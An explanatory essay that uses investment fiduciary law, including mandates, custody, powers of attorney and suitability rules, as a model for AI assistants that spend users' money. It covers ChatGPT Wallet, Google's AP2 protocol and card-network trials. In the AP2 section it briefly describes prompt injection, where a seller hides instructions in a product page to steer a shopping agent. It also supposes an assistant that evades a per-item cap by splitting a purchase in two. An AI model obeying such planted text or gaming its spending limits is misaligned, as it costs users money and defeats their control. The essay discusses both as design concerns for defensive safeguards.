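# Discretionary Money Management and Fiduciary Duty as a Model for AI Assistants That Spend

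## What it means to hand over money decisions completely

In discretionary money management, one party decides what happens to another person's money, and carries out those decisions, without asking each time. The principal, whom investment firms call the "client", is the person who owns the money or for whom it is held. The delegate makes the decisions, and may be a portfolio manager, a trustee, a relative with a power of attorney, or a firm whose software does the choosing. Most of the law on how delegates must behave falls under fiduciary duty. A fiduciary is someone legally required to use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit.

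These old arrangements are relevant to AI because companies have started to build assistants that buy things with a user's money. Investment clients and trust beneficiaries have lived with the same kind of delegation for generations, and the conditions that make it tolerable for them are a reasonable starting point for rules that might govern an AI system.

### Orders, advice and discretion

Take a retired teacher with $400,000 in savings, most of it in shares. She thinks she may be carrying too much risk.

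She could decide on her own to sell $50,000 of shares and buy government bonds with the proceeds, then tell a broker to do it. The broker carries out the order without judging whether it is wise. The British term for this is "execution-only". The Financial Conduct Authority's *Wealth management survey report 2026* (2026) describes execution-only clients as those who make their own investment decisions without advice or portfolio management from the firm.

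She could instead go to an adviser, who considers her pension, her debts and her tolerance for risk, and recommends the same switch. She can refuse, wait, or ask for reasons, and no money moves until she agrees. Some advisers then place the trade themselves, while others leave it to her, as when an adviser suggests how to divide up a workplace retirement account that only she can change.

Under discretionary authority, a client signs an agreement once, recording that she wants a steady income and cannot stand large losses. When the manager later sells shares and buys bonds, she finds out from her next statement. Her consent covered a class of decisions, most of which neither she nor the manager could have described when she signed.

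Advice and discretion differ less in practice than on paper. A client who approves every recommendation without reading it has handed over nearly as much control as one who signed a discretionary agreement. However, she can still refuse each recommendation before the adviser acts on it, and the adviser has to put it into words first.

Even under full discretion, the principal still sets the goal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives two examples of how widely discretion can vary in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), its fullest account of what American advisers owe their clients and a main source for what follows. One adviser monitors and adjusts a retail client's shares and bonds with few restrictions on the mix. Another runs a bond portfolio for a fund under a contract that sets how concentrated the holdings may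 be, how creditworthy the borrowers must be, and how long the bonds may run. Both advisers pick the securities, but the second has far less discretion.

### The delegates

Four kinds of delegate come up often in this subject, and they differ in how much control the principal keeps. The table shows the usual legal position in common-law countries such as the United States and England, though agreements and local statutes vary.

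| Delegate | Who sets the goal | Who owns the assets | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | The client, in the management agreement | The client | The client, by giving notice; the manager may also resign |
| Trustee | The person who creates the trust, in the trust document | The trustee holds legal title; the beneficiaries hold the right to benefit | The creator, if she kept a power to revoke; otherwise the trust's own terms, a court or, in some cases, the beneficiaries acting together |
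| Robo-advisor | The client, through answers to a questionnaire | The client | The client, by closing the account |
| Holder of a power of attorney | The person who grants the power | That same person | That person, while mentally capable; a court can step in later, and death ends the power |

The portfolio manager is an agent, someone who acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The SEC uses these terms and ties the adviser's specific obligations to the functions the adviser has agreed to take on as agent. If the teacher loses confidence in her manager, she can hire another, and she owns the shares and bonds throughout.

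A trust hands over even more control. If the teacher puts her savings in trust for a grandson, the trustee becomes the legal owner, deals with banks and brokers in the trustee's own name, and may even choose how much to pay out and when. The grandson is the beneficiary, which means the trustee holds the property for his benefit. He normally cannot give the trustee orders, and he cannot dismiss the trustee just because he would have chosen differently.

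A power of attorney is a document that authorises someone, often a relative with no financial training, to act for the person who signs it. Many people sign one in case illness or age leaves them unable to manage their affairs. A "durable" or "lasting" power continues after the signer loses mental capacity, when the signer can no longer check what the holder does or withdraw the authority.

A robo-advisor stands in the same legal position as the portfolio manager, although software sets and adjusts the portfolio. The SEC states that automated advisers are subject to all the requirements of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, including the fiduciary duty. That duty falls on the registered firm, so American regulators already have one answer to who is responsible when a program decides. The answer depends on a firm having registered as an adviser, and whether the provider of a shopping assistant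 owes a comparable duty is a separate question.

The common feature of the four is easier to describe by function than by legal form. *The Transnational Formation and Institutionalization of Fiduciary Law* (Davis, Kuntz and Shaffer, 2023) argues that every legal system has to deal with one person holding discretionary power over the interests of another. This is its reply to the objection that fiduciary law belongs only to countries with an English legal inheritance, since the trust grew out of English equity and the civil-law countries of continental Europe had no tradition of it. Countries deal with such power using quite different legal tools. Germany handles much of this through contract. France introduced a substitute for the trust, *la fiducie*, and Japan adopted the trust itself, which then spread to South Korea, Taiwan and China.

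### How much money people hand over

The sums are very large, although the headline totals overstate them. The Investment Adviser Association's *Industry Statistics* (2026), based on the trade body's annual review of regulatory filings, reports that SEC-registered advisers managed $176.8 trillion for 73.7 million clients in 2025. The previous edition, *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (2025), puts the discretionary share for 2024 at 91.6% of $144.6 trillion, or roughly $132 trillion. The SEC counted about $128 trillion in total at the end of 2023, and The Wealth Advisor, a trade publication, reported from SEC data that firms managed over 91% of that with discretion.

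The $132 trillion total includes pension plans, mutual funds and private funds as well as the savings of people like the teacher. It also counts some money twice, because when an adviser puts a client's money into a fund that a second adviser runs, both firms report it. The Investment Adviser Association warns that its total is significantly larger than the underlying assets. Ordinary savers are still the largest group of clients by number. In 2024, the firms managed assets for 48 million individuals below the industry's threshold for high net worth.

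European figures separate discretionary mandates from investment funds. EFAMA, the European fund managers' association, put assets under management at €30 trillion at the end of 2023, with 43% in discretionary mandates and the rest in funds. The mandates come mostly from institutions, because managers usually offer retail investors a fund instead. The discretionary share is lower than in the American filings, probably more because of how the assets are counted than because Europeans are reluctant to delegate. A fund's manager also chooses investments without consulting the people who own the units, and the American filings count fund assets in the same total as individual accounts.

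British data gives the closest view of individual clients. The FCA counts 1.3 million portfolio-management clients, up 20% since 2022, and 4.2 million execution-only clients. The firms serving them manage almost £1 trillion. People who use discretionary or advisory services typically hold around £650,000, about twice as much as those who make their own decisions. About 5,400 investment managers look after the 1.3 million portfolio-management clients, or about 240 clients each. A manager who had to call all 240 before every trade would have little time for other work, which is a large part of why discretion exists.

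### The problem of unobserved discretion

Suppose the teacher's manager moves $100,000 of her savings into a fund that loses a tenth of its value by the end of the year. Her account statement won't show whether he chose sensibly and was unlucky, lazily bought the same fund for every client that week, or was paid by the fund's sponsor to place clients there.

Handing over money decisions creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The delegate knows more than the principal, which is usually why she hired him, and he acts where she cannot see him. He can sometimes gain by serving her badly. She cannot reliably judge his effort or honesty from investment results, because luck affects returns far more than either does over any period short enough to be useful to her.

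The way managers are paid can bring their interests closer to their clients'. The Investment Adviser Association argues that fees set as a percentage of assets, which more than 94% of advisers have offered since 2000, align the adviser with the client because the fee rises and falls with the portfolio. They do, but only weakly. At a fee of 1% a year, the $10,000 that the teacher lost reduces her manager's annual income by $100. A one-off payment of $1,000 from the fund's sponsor would make up for ten years of those lost fees.

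She can and should forbid particular things in the contract. But a list long enough to settle every decision in advance would turn the manager back into a broker carrying out orders, and she would need his expertise to write it. Markets also produce situations that nobody listed. The SEC makes a related point when it quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, on why courts are unlikely to enforce a sweeping release of an agent from fiduciary obligations. A principal who signs one exposes herself to exploitation that she could not have foreseen. If she instead consents to a specific transaction or type of conduct, she can weigh the risk.

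Fiduciary law governs what the contract leaves open, using standards instead of instructions. The adviser must act in the client's best interest, take care, and not put their own interests first. The SEC describes this as a duty "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", a phrase from the legal scholar Arthur Laby, and divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. With full disclosure and informed consent, the client and adviser can agree to narrow what the duty requires in practice, but they cannot remove it. A clause stating that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary would be inconsistent with the Act, however sophisticated the client.

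Some commenters on the SEC's draft wanted the duty set out as a formal rule. The Commission declined, reasoning that broad principles hold advisers to a standard while leaving them room to meet it across very different services. But because neither the Act nor the SEC's rules define the duty specifically, an adviser may not know what it requires until a regulator or a court reviews what he did. Such enforcement also comes after the harm, and only if somebody notices, so the standard gives little protection to a client who never learns what the adviser did on her behalf.

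In the United States an investment adviser is a fiduciary even if the client approves every trade, so the duty is not limited to managers with discretion. Brokerage firms are not fiduciaries, the Investment Adviser Association notes. A separate rule requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security, whereas an adviser's duty covers the whole relationship. Countries also classify the duty of care differently. According to Davis and colleagues, American law treats care as a fiduciary obligation, while English and Australian courts expressly refuse to, though English managers must still take care.

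### An assistant that spends

A spending assistant is an AI system that chooses purchases and pays for them with a user's money. If a user told it to buy the household's groceries for under $600 a month, it would choose the shop, the brands and the delivery day, and the user would see what it had bought when the order arrived.

A shopping search stops much earlier. It finds and ranks products, then leaves the buying to the user. A checkout button shortens the user's part, but the user still makes the decision. When OpenAI introduced such a button in ChatGPT in September 2025, users had to click "Buy" and confirm the shipping and payment details, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. In the teacher's terms, this is advice followed by an order. The same is true of ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began rolling out in November 2026. Help Net Security's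 *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that the user approves each purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. But The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set.

Once users take that step, they will face the teacher's problem with groceries and plane tickets instead of bonds. The arrangements she might use depend on seven conditions, which can also be applied to an assistant that spends. Her mandate sets what the delegate may do, for what purpose and within what limits. Suitability means its decisions fit her circumstances, her goals and the risk she can bear. Care is the inquiry, skill and attention the task requires, and loyalty means the delegate does not put its own interests, or those of third parties, ahead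 of hers. Reporting lets her see what the delegate has done, revocation lets her take back its authority, and redress gives her a way to recover a loss for which the delegate is answerable.

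## Granting authority: what a mandate permits and forbids

Before a broker in the United States can trade at his own discretion, FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, requires the customer to authorise a named individual in writing. A partner, officer or manager of the firm must then accept the account in writing. If the teacher only tells her broker by phone to do whatever he thinks best, he has no authority to do so. Investment advisers, who answer to the SEC, usually get their authority from the management agreement and a limited power of attorney that lets them place trades.

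Once the firm has signed, a supervisor must promptly approve each of the broker's discretionary orders in writing. The supervisor must also frequently review the accounts for trades that are excessive in size or frequency, given the account's resources and character. The rule sets no number for "excessive", so the supervisor has to judge each account individually. Forty trades a year might suit one account but drain another through commissions.

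The customer also authorises a particular person. FINRA's current rule requires authorisation to a "stated individual or individuals", and FINRA once proposed requiring a dated authorisation to a "named natural person". Under either wording, a customer who has authorised one broker has not authorised his replacement. A spending assistant has no obvious equivalent to the named broker. The provider can replace the underlying model overnight, so a user who was happy with the assistant's choices may later have a different system making them.

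FINRA makes an exception to its requirement for written authority when a broker chooses only the time and price of a trade. If the teacher tells her broker to buy 200 shares of a named company at a good moment today, he needs no written authority because she has already picked the security and the amount. His discretion ends with the business day unless she signs and dates a longer authorization. The American Bazaar reports an example from Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, in which a customer asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, and the chatbot finds a pair and buys it. By FINRA's test, this is full discretion because the customer never chose the headphones. If she had named a specific pair and asked the chatbot to wait for the price to fall, it would have had discretion only over price and time.

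The rule also accepts a customer's silence in place of written authority in a narrow case. A firm may move customers in bulk from one money market fund to another, for example when two funds merge, if it first sends each customer a letter comparing the funds' fees and objectives and then waits at least 30 days. A supermarket does something similar when it replaces an out-of-stock brand, though with less notice and much less at stake.

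### Limits on what the manager may buy

Written guidelines narrow the authority further. A pension fund might cap any one company at 5% of the portfolio, rule out bonds below a certain credit rating and forbid borrowing. Large managers code such limits into their trading software, which blocks an offending order before it reaches the market. Even a numerical limit can need interpreting. If a holding starts at 4% of the portfolio and doubles in price, it exceeds the 5% cap without a trade, so the guidelines have to specify whether the manager must then sell.

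Smaller clients get a version of this through Rule 3a-4 under the US Investment Company Act of 1940. A firm that manages thousands of small accounts in the same way resembles a mutual fund and might have to register as one. It avoids that risk by meeting the conditions in *§ 270.3a-4 Status of investment advisory programs*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The firm must manage each account according to that client's finances and objectives, accept any reasonable restrictions the client imposes, contact the client at least once a year, and send quarterly statements.

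Under the rule, a client can name securities, or types of securities, that the manager must not buy or must sell if the account holds them. She has no matching right to make the manager buy anything, so the teacher can bar tobacco shares but can't insist on shares in her nephew's company. A veto leaves the manager to choose among the remaining securities, whereas a compulsory purchase would put the client in charge of part of the account while he stayed answerable for all of it. A mandate for household shopping, however, will contain orders as well as vetoes, because people want an assistant to obey "get the oat milk we always have" and also to use its own judgment about washing powder.

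The client keeps other rights as if she held the assets outside the programme. She can withdraw cash or securities, vote her shares, receive notice of each trade, and sue a company whose securities she holds without asking the manager to join in.

### Keeping the money out of the manager's hands

Bernard Madoff's clients had mandates too, including a signed trading authorisation that expressly limited his firm to buying and selling securities and options. But the same firm held their money and wrote their account statements. Madoff put deposits into a bank account, bought few if any of the shares he reported, and paid departing clients with newer clients' money. His staff made up the trades afterwards using old market prices. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious, and clients had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion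 of the money they had paid in. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's staff had never checked the trades with an independent party.

Separate custody makes it much harder for a manager to report trades that never happened. An independent bank or broker holds the assets, and the manager can only send it instructions to trade. Cash leaves the account when securities come in, and the custodian sends its own statements straight to the client, who can compare them with the manager's. The manager can still make foolish trades, or too many of them.

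The custodian has to be separate from the adviser in practice, however. Some European funds that invested with Madoff had a large bank as custodian on paper, but the bank had delegated the safekeeping back to Madoff's firm. The SEC tightened its custody rule in 2009 but still lets advisers hold client assets themselves or through an affiliate. Advisers that do so now need surprise inspections by an independent accountant and a report on their internal controls.

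An adviser can also acquire custody by accident. Wirig and Poorbaugh, in *The SEC provides new custody rule*, describe February 2017 staff guidance on what the SEC calls "inadvertent custody". This can happen when a client's agreement with her bank lets the adviser withdraw money, even though the adviser's own contract with her does not. The SEC judges custody by what the bank would allow. Users of shopping assistants can easily create the same mismatch. Someone who saves an ordinary credit card in a shop account, then tells the assistant in chat to spend no more than $50, has set a limit that neither the shop nor the bank can see.

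Custody protects an investor partly because a trade leaves something of value in the account. A spending assistant routinely sends money to third parties, which a custodian is meant to stop a portfolio manager from doing. Keeping the user's bank separate from the assistant's provider therefore does much less to limit the damage from a bad choice, though it still helps protect against invented purchases and theft.

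### Powers that a general grant leaves out

Someone who signs a power of attorney covering "everything" may be granting less than she thinks. More than half of American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute from 2006. Under it, a general grant covers banking, property, taxes, investments and most other business. It does not cover the following acts, which the document must authorise expressly:

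- making gifts
- creating, changing or ending a living trust
- changing who inherits through joint ownership or a beneficiary designation
- handing the authority on to somebody else
- waiving the principal's rights as beneficiary of a survivor annuity or retirement plan
- exercising powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for others
- refusing property that is due to the principal

Most of these acts either give the principal nothing in return or change what happens to her property when she dies. They can also look ordinary to a bank clerk who sees only a signature and an amount. The Act's standard form warns that granting these powers could significantly reduce the principal's property, and it has her initial each one separately. Even an express power to make gifts is limited by default to the annual federal gift tax exclusion for each recipient, which is $19,000 in 2026. A holder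 who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant cannot use his authority to benefit himself unless the document allows it.

The same technique would suit a spending assistant. A user who says "handle the shopping" probably hasn't considered whether that includes sending flowers to a cousin, taking a loan at the checkout, starting an auto-renewing subscription, or passing the job to another company's agent. A provider could exclude all of these from the general grant and ask the user to authorize each one specifically. That would take her a minute at the start and protect her better than a long list of banned products, because mistakes in these areas keep costing money or cannot be undone.

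### ChatGPT Wallet and approval at the checkout

OpenAI's payment product avoids most of these problems by granting no discretion. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a wallet that "requires a security check for every purchase". The user saves a card once and asks a "dot", OpenAI's personal agent, to find something. The dot fills the basket and prepares the checkout. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card before she approves. The Paypers explains that the card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The dot pays with it and never handles the real card details.

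Some press coverage describes a more independent product than OpenAI does. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* reports that agents can order groceries "autonomously" within limits that the user sets, but later says that the user must approve each purchase. OpenAI's own account supports only the approval requirement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that controls over spending limits, product categories and time periods are planned but are not part of the initial rollout.

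The record-keeping is partly independent of the provider. The user's bank statement will list each merchant and amount, so OpenAI could not easily invent a purchase as Madoff invented trades. Bank statements rarely show items, so to check those the user needs both OpenAI's record of what she approved and the merchant's confirmation of what it sold. She needs both because, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI cautions that approving a payment does not necessarily mean an order went through.

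Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and AI company founder, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that requiring approval for every purchase will not last and should not. An agent that needs such approval, she writes, is just a faster checkout button. She is right that an agent saves little effort if the user must approve each basket, but few consumers seem eager to delegate purchases. Dellinger reports in *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet* that agents placed four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats orders in the last week of October, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries. The Business Times' *您会信任人工智能代理为您购物吗？* cites a September 2026 survey of more than 16,000 consumers in seven countries, in which 74% would let an agent compare prices and 21% would let it complete a purchase by itself.

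Those figures partly reflect which businesses agents can access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, reports that United Airlines, Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan block agents. Banks similarly turned away people holding powers of attorney. The Uniform Act therefore gives a bank seven business days to accept a properly acknowledged document or ask for further proof, and a court can order the bank to accept it if the refusal is unjustified. Shops have no comparable duty to deal with a customer's software.

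### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for the step that OpenAI has put off. It lets merchants and payment companies check that a user authorised a purchase her agent makes when she isn't there to confirm it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Press articles often use the names from an earlier version, "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate".

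Suppose the teacher wants school shoes for her grandson, for under $80, from either of two shops, and doesn't want to approve the final choice. The purchase would go like this:

1. The shopping agent turns her request into a set of constraints and writes them into two "open" mandates, so called because no particular purchase is attached yet.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model behind it, shows her the constraints, and she signs them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
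3. The agent picks a pair of shoes, and the shop sends back a signed description of the basket and its price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that basket. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, ties them to it, so any later change to the shoes or the price would show.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against her constraints, and the shop checks the basket. If both checks pass, the shop returns a signed receipt for the basket, and the shop's payment processor returns one for the payment.

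When the user is present, she signs the finished basket herself instead, much as a Wallet user does.

The designers assumed that the shopping agent might be the attacker. Every check must therefore run in deterministic code, conventional software that gives the same answer each time, and never in a language model. A dishonest seller who hides instructions in a product page might trick the agent into trying to buy $300 shoes, but the payment would exceed the $80 limit and be rejected. The seller could still trick the agent into buying an overpriced $79 pair. The protocol also doesn't specify how the agent turns a conversation into constraints. If the agent records size 13 when the buyer said size 3, only she can catch the error, by reading the signing screen.

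Eco, a payments vendor, lists allowed merchants and acceptable line items among the constraints on the checkout side. The shop checks these constraints and also has an interest in making the sale, but this is less of a concern because a shop that ignores a failed check leaves signed evidence that it did. The Payment Mandate goes to the payment companies, so a price ceiling in it need not reach the seller, who might otherwise charge right up to it.

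AP2 suits single errands better than a standing arrangement. The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, to stop it using one permission for several baskets. A year of household shopping would therefore need either many new signatures or another layer on top of the protocol. The provider could sign for the user, since AP2 accepts open mandates signed by agent providers on a trusted list. The merchant would then have proof of what the provider claims the user authorised, which is weaker than the user's own signature. AP2 currently leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so it has no settled way to express one of the powers that the Uniform Act requires to be granted expressly.

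### Card networks and banks

Visa and Mastercard have so far said more publicly about principles and trials than about detailed rules for what an agent may decide. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects consumers to approve most agent purchases at first, after a notification from the agent. Stephen Karpin, who runs Visa in Asia-Pacific, told The Business Times (in an article produced in partnership with Singapore's central bank and the Global Finance & Technology Network) that consumers should be able to set an amount and decide when the agent must ask first. He also wants the system to pause unusual transactions and alert the user, and to record both the instructions and the approval.

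Mastercard's European trials in 2026 left final approval to a person. *Kaj se zgodi, ko začne umetna inteligenca nakupovati namesto nas?*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, describes one in which an agent suggested a coffee tasting, then booked it and paid the deposit once the customer had agreed. In a Dutch trial, an agent found concert tickets within a budget and waited for confirmation. By June, every European bank that issues Mastercard cards was ready for payments by agents at the network level, though their customers couldn't necessarily use them for everyday shopping.

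Businesses may hand over more authority sooner. Fortune reports that Mastercard plans to let a coffee shop authorise an agent to buy advertising and web services for a launch. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding agents buying computing services on their own within limits the user sets. It also notes that neither company yet knows exactly what the product will look like.

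British banks already enforce a mandate of this kind, though for a much narrower purpose. With a variable recurring payment, a customer consents once, through her bank, to a series of payments that another firm will start. The consent caps each payment and the total for a period such as a month, and it can have an end date. The bank then allows payments within those limits without asking her again and rejects any that exceed them. The competition authority required the largest banks to offer this for "sweeping", or moving money between a customer's own accounts, for instance to pay off an overdraft. Banks and regulators have been working to extend it to payments to businesses, starting with payees such as utilities and government bodies.

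The arrangement has a clear advantage over a limit typed into a chat window because the bank that holds the money also keeps the count, and the firm asking for payment cannot alter it. But the bank sees only a payee, an amount and a date, so it cannot tell whether a payment bought a week's groceries or a case of whisky.

### A mandate for a household

Here is what the teacher might sign if she wanted an assistant to run her shopping:

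1. Purpose: keep a household of two in food, cleaning supplies, toiletries and small household goods, at sensible prices and without waste.
2. Spend no more than $1,200 in a calendar month, including tax and delivery.
3. Spend no more than $150 on any one item.
4. Do not buy alcohol, tobacco, medicines, gift cards or presents, and do not borrow or start a subscription.
5. Ask before buying anything nonrefundable.
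6. This authority ends one year from today.

| Term | What software can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Very little | Whether a purchase is useful and fairly priced |
| $1,200 a month | A running total, if one party sees every payment | Whether to hold money back for the last week |
| $150 an item | The price of each line in the basket | Whether two linked purchases are really one item |
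| Excluded categories | The labels a shop puts on its goods | Goods that the labels describe badly |
| Ask if nonrefundable | A refund flag, where the shop provides one | Whether store credit counts as a refund |
| One year | The date | How to treat an order placed in the final week |

No system described above enforces the whole list. Wallet enforces none of it in advance, so the teacher has to check every term herself on the approval screen. AP2 could limit an agent to approved items and shops, one purchase at a time. A variable recurring payment could apply the monthly cap and the end date, but it isn't designed for an agent buying from dozens of shops.

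The monthly cap is the most valuable term to automate, because it limits the total loss to $14,400 over the year however badly the assistant chooses. Each shop sees only its own sales, so a single party has to add up the payments. That should be her bank or card issuer, because whoever spends the money shouldn't also keep the only record of it. Madoff's clients relied on account statements from his own firm, and the statements were false. The $150 limit on each item is harder to automate, because her bank sees only the total of each payment. A $212 supermarket payment could be for one item or forty, so the shop or the assistant itself has to check the prices. The assistant could also stay inside the limit by buying a $280 shelving unit as two $140 halves.

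Hard limits can also block purchases the customer might have approved. Delo imagines a customer who wants a computer for no more than €1,000, and an agent that finds a better one for slightly more. A human buyer would call and ask. Software that rejects the payment leaves the customer with the worse computer, but letting it make its own exceptions would remove the limit. The mandate should therefore include a way for the agent to ask the customer.

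Read literally, the fifth term would require the assistant to ask before most purchases of fresh food, since few shops take it back when a customer changes her mind. Wagman gives nearly the same words, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", as an example of what a good mandate should contain, and wants merchants and payment companies to be able to verify such conditions. The teacher would do better with "ask before spending more than $40 on anything, other than fresh food, that the shop won't take back for cash". Software can check more of this version, provided shops publish their refund terms in machine-readable form. However, it is three times as long and still doesn't cover items with a 20% restocking fee.

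Numerical limits cannot fully capture a mandate's purpose. An assistant that bought eight bottles of olive oil at $140 each would spend $1,120 on food and leave $80 for everything else, yet it would stay within the monthly cap and the item limit and avoid every excluded category. Wagman's complaint that current permissions centre on price, timing and product applies here. FINRA handles the equivalent problem with a test for trades "excessive in size or frequency" for the account, which a supervisor has to apply. Software could do part of that supervisor's job by detecting that this household has never bought more than one bottle and holding the payment until the teacher replies, though it cannot settle whether eight bottles are a waste.

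## Suitability: finding out what the client wants

Eight bottles of olive oil would be a sensible purchase if the teacher were about to cook for a wedding. The assistant couldn't learn that from her mandate, so it would have to know something about her. Investment managers face the same problem. Thousands of portfolios could produce a steady income without large losses, and the right one depends on the client. In both the United States and Europe, suitability therefore starts with the manager's duty to ask clients about themselves.

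### What a manager has to find out

Before advising a retail client, an American adviser must at least make a reasonable inquiry into the client's financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals, which the SEC calls the client's "investment profile". An adviser who draws up a full financial plan would generally also need to know about the client's debts, marital status, tax status and insurance. The SEC never adopted the separate suitability rule it proposed in 1994, but it treats the obligation as part of the fiduciary duty.

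In the European Union, the equivalent rules come from MiFID II, the directive that governs investment firms. A portfolio manager must learn what the client knows about investing, what she can afford to lose, what she wants the money for and how much risk she will tolerate. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) that a firm without this information must not manage her money. A more detailed regulation, in a section headed *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, applies the suitability test to each transaction, including those a manager makes at his own discretion. The transaction must meet the client's objectives and match her risk tolerance, and she must be able to bear the financial risk.

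Risk tolerance and capacity for loss are easy to confuse. If the teacher's pension covers all her bills, she could lose $100,000 of her savings and live as before, but she might not sleep for a month. She has a high capacity for loss and a low tolerance for risk. A neighbour with the same savings, no pension and a taste for gambling has the opposite combination. A careful manager would limit each person's risk to the lower of the two.

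ESMA also explains why a manager needs facts that seem to have little to do with investing. A married client may not be legally free to commit assets that belong partly to her husband. A child about to start university, an insecure job or a planned house purchase can change how much she can afford to lose and how soon she will need the money.

An adviser may generally rely on what the client tells him about her finances, and the SEC wouldn't hold him responsible for poor advice if she had misled him. ESMA expects firms to do more checking, and in particular not to rely on clients' ratings of their own knowledge. A firm that asks "How well do you understand bonds?" learns mainly how confident the client is, and would learn more by asking what happens to a bond's price when interest rates rise.

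The firm, not the client, must then judge whether an investment is suitable. ESMA tells firms not to ask clients to confirm that a product suits them, and a disclaimer does not shift that responsibility to the client. This would matter a lot for spending assistants, because a provider could easily show a user a basket that its software had chosen, have her tap "approve", and later treat the tap as proof that the basket was right for her.

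### When to ask again

A client's profile goes out of date, and the SEC gives retirement, a change in marital status and a change in tax law as events that could require an adviser to ask again. In its 2018 draft, the SEC wrote that an adviser "must" update the profile, but the final version makes the duty depend on what is reasonable, including whether the adviser knows of something that could make the profile wrong. An adviser who gives only one-time advice has no duty to update the profile.

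This leaves a gap when the client doesn't mention that her life has changed. Firms that run many small accounts in the same way must contact each client yearly, which partly fills the gap. Trust law can be stricter. In the Massachusetts case *Marsman v. Nasca*, the court faulted a trustee for failing to ask about a beneficiary's finances.

The inquiry is narrower for institutional clients. A manager who runs a pension fund's investment-grade bonds needs to understand the fund's objectives for those bonds, but not for its other assets. The manager normally has to update those objectives only if the contract requires it. A similar limit could reasonably apply to a spending assistant that buys only groceries. It needs to know the food budget and the household's allergies, but has no good reason to ask about the mortgage.

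The EU has been trying to change its suitability rules through a broader package called the Retail Investment Strategy. Negotiators agreed a text in December 2025 that would have required firms to base suitability assessments on "proportionate and necessary" information, according to FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers*. Parliament rejected the directive on 12 November 2026 by 300 votes to 286, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). William Fry's *Parliament Rejects RIS Directive, Backs PRIIPs Amendment* (2026) explains that members can still table new amendments before another vote. Until a new text passes, firms have to follow the existing suitability rules.

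### How answers become a portfolio

The standard theoretical link between a client's attitude to risk and her portfolio is a formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

- w is the share of her money to hold in risky assets, such as shares.
- μ is the return she can expect from those assets each year.
- r is the return on a safe asset, such as short-term government debt.
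- σ is the volatility of the risky assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return. Squared, it gives the variance.
- γ (gamma) is her risk aversion, and a higher number means she dislikes risk more.

The formula can be derived from a simplified version of the problem, in which she values a portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty for risk, r + w(μ − r) − ½γw²σ². Each extra dollar in shares adds the same expected return but a larger penalty than the one before. She should add shares until the gain from a little more, μ − r, equals the added penalty, γwσ². Solving for w gives the formula.

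The table applies it to the teacher's $400,000, assuming shares return 4 percentage points a year more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 16%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Share in risky assets | Amount in risky assets | Loss if they fall by 30% | Largest pay cut she would risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | $312,500 | $93,750 | 33% |
| 4 | 39% | $156,250 | $46,875 | 19% |
| 8 | 20% | $78,125 | $23,438 | 9% |

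The last column turns γ into a question that someone could answer. *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (Barsky, Juster and colleagues, 1997) describes a survey that asked older Americans about a job with an even chance of doubling their income for life or cutting it by some fraction. In the theory behind the formula, a person with a γ of 4 would accept the gamble if the possible cut were 19% or less, while a person with a γ of 8 would accept it only if the cut were 9% or less. Few people could say confidently which of the two they are, yet the first should hold twice as much in shares as the second.

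Like the client's answers, the firm's forecast of returns is uncertain. If the firm expects shares to beat the safe asset by 3 percentage points instead of 4, the portion of the portfolio held in shares falls from 39% to 29% for a client with a γ of 4. She may never see that forecast, although this difference in it changes her portfolio about as much as a moderate change in her attitude to risk would.

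Her other resources matter too. The teacher's pension pays a fixed amount each month, much like a bond. If it is worth $400,000 in today's money, she has $800,000 in total, half of it already in something safe. With a γ of 4, the formula gives a 39% share allocation for the larger sum, which is $312,500, or 78% of her savings. A firm that measured her attitude to risk perfectly but forgot to ask about the pension would put only half that amount into shares.

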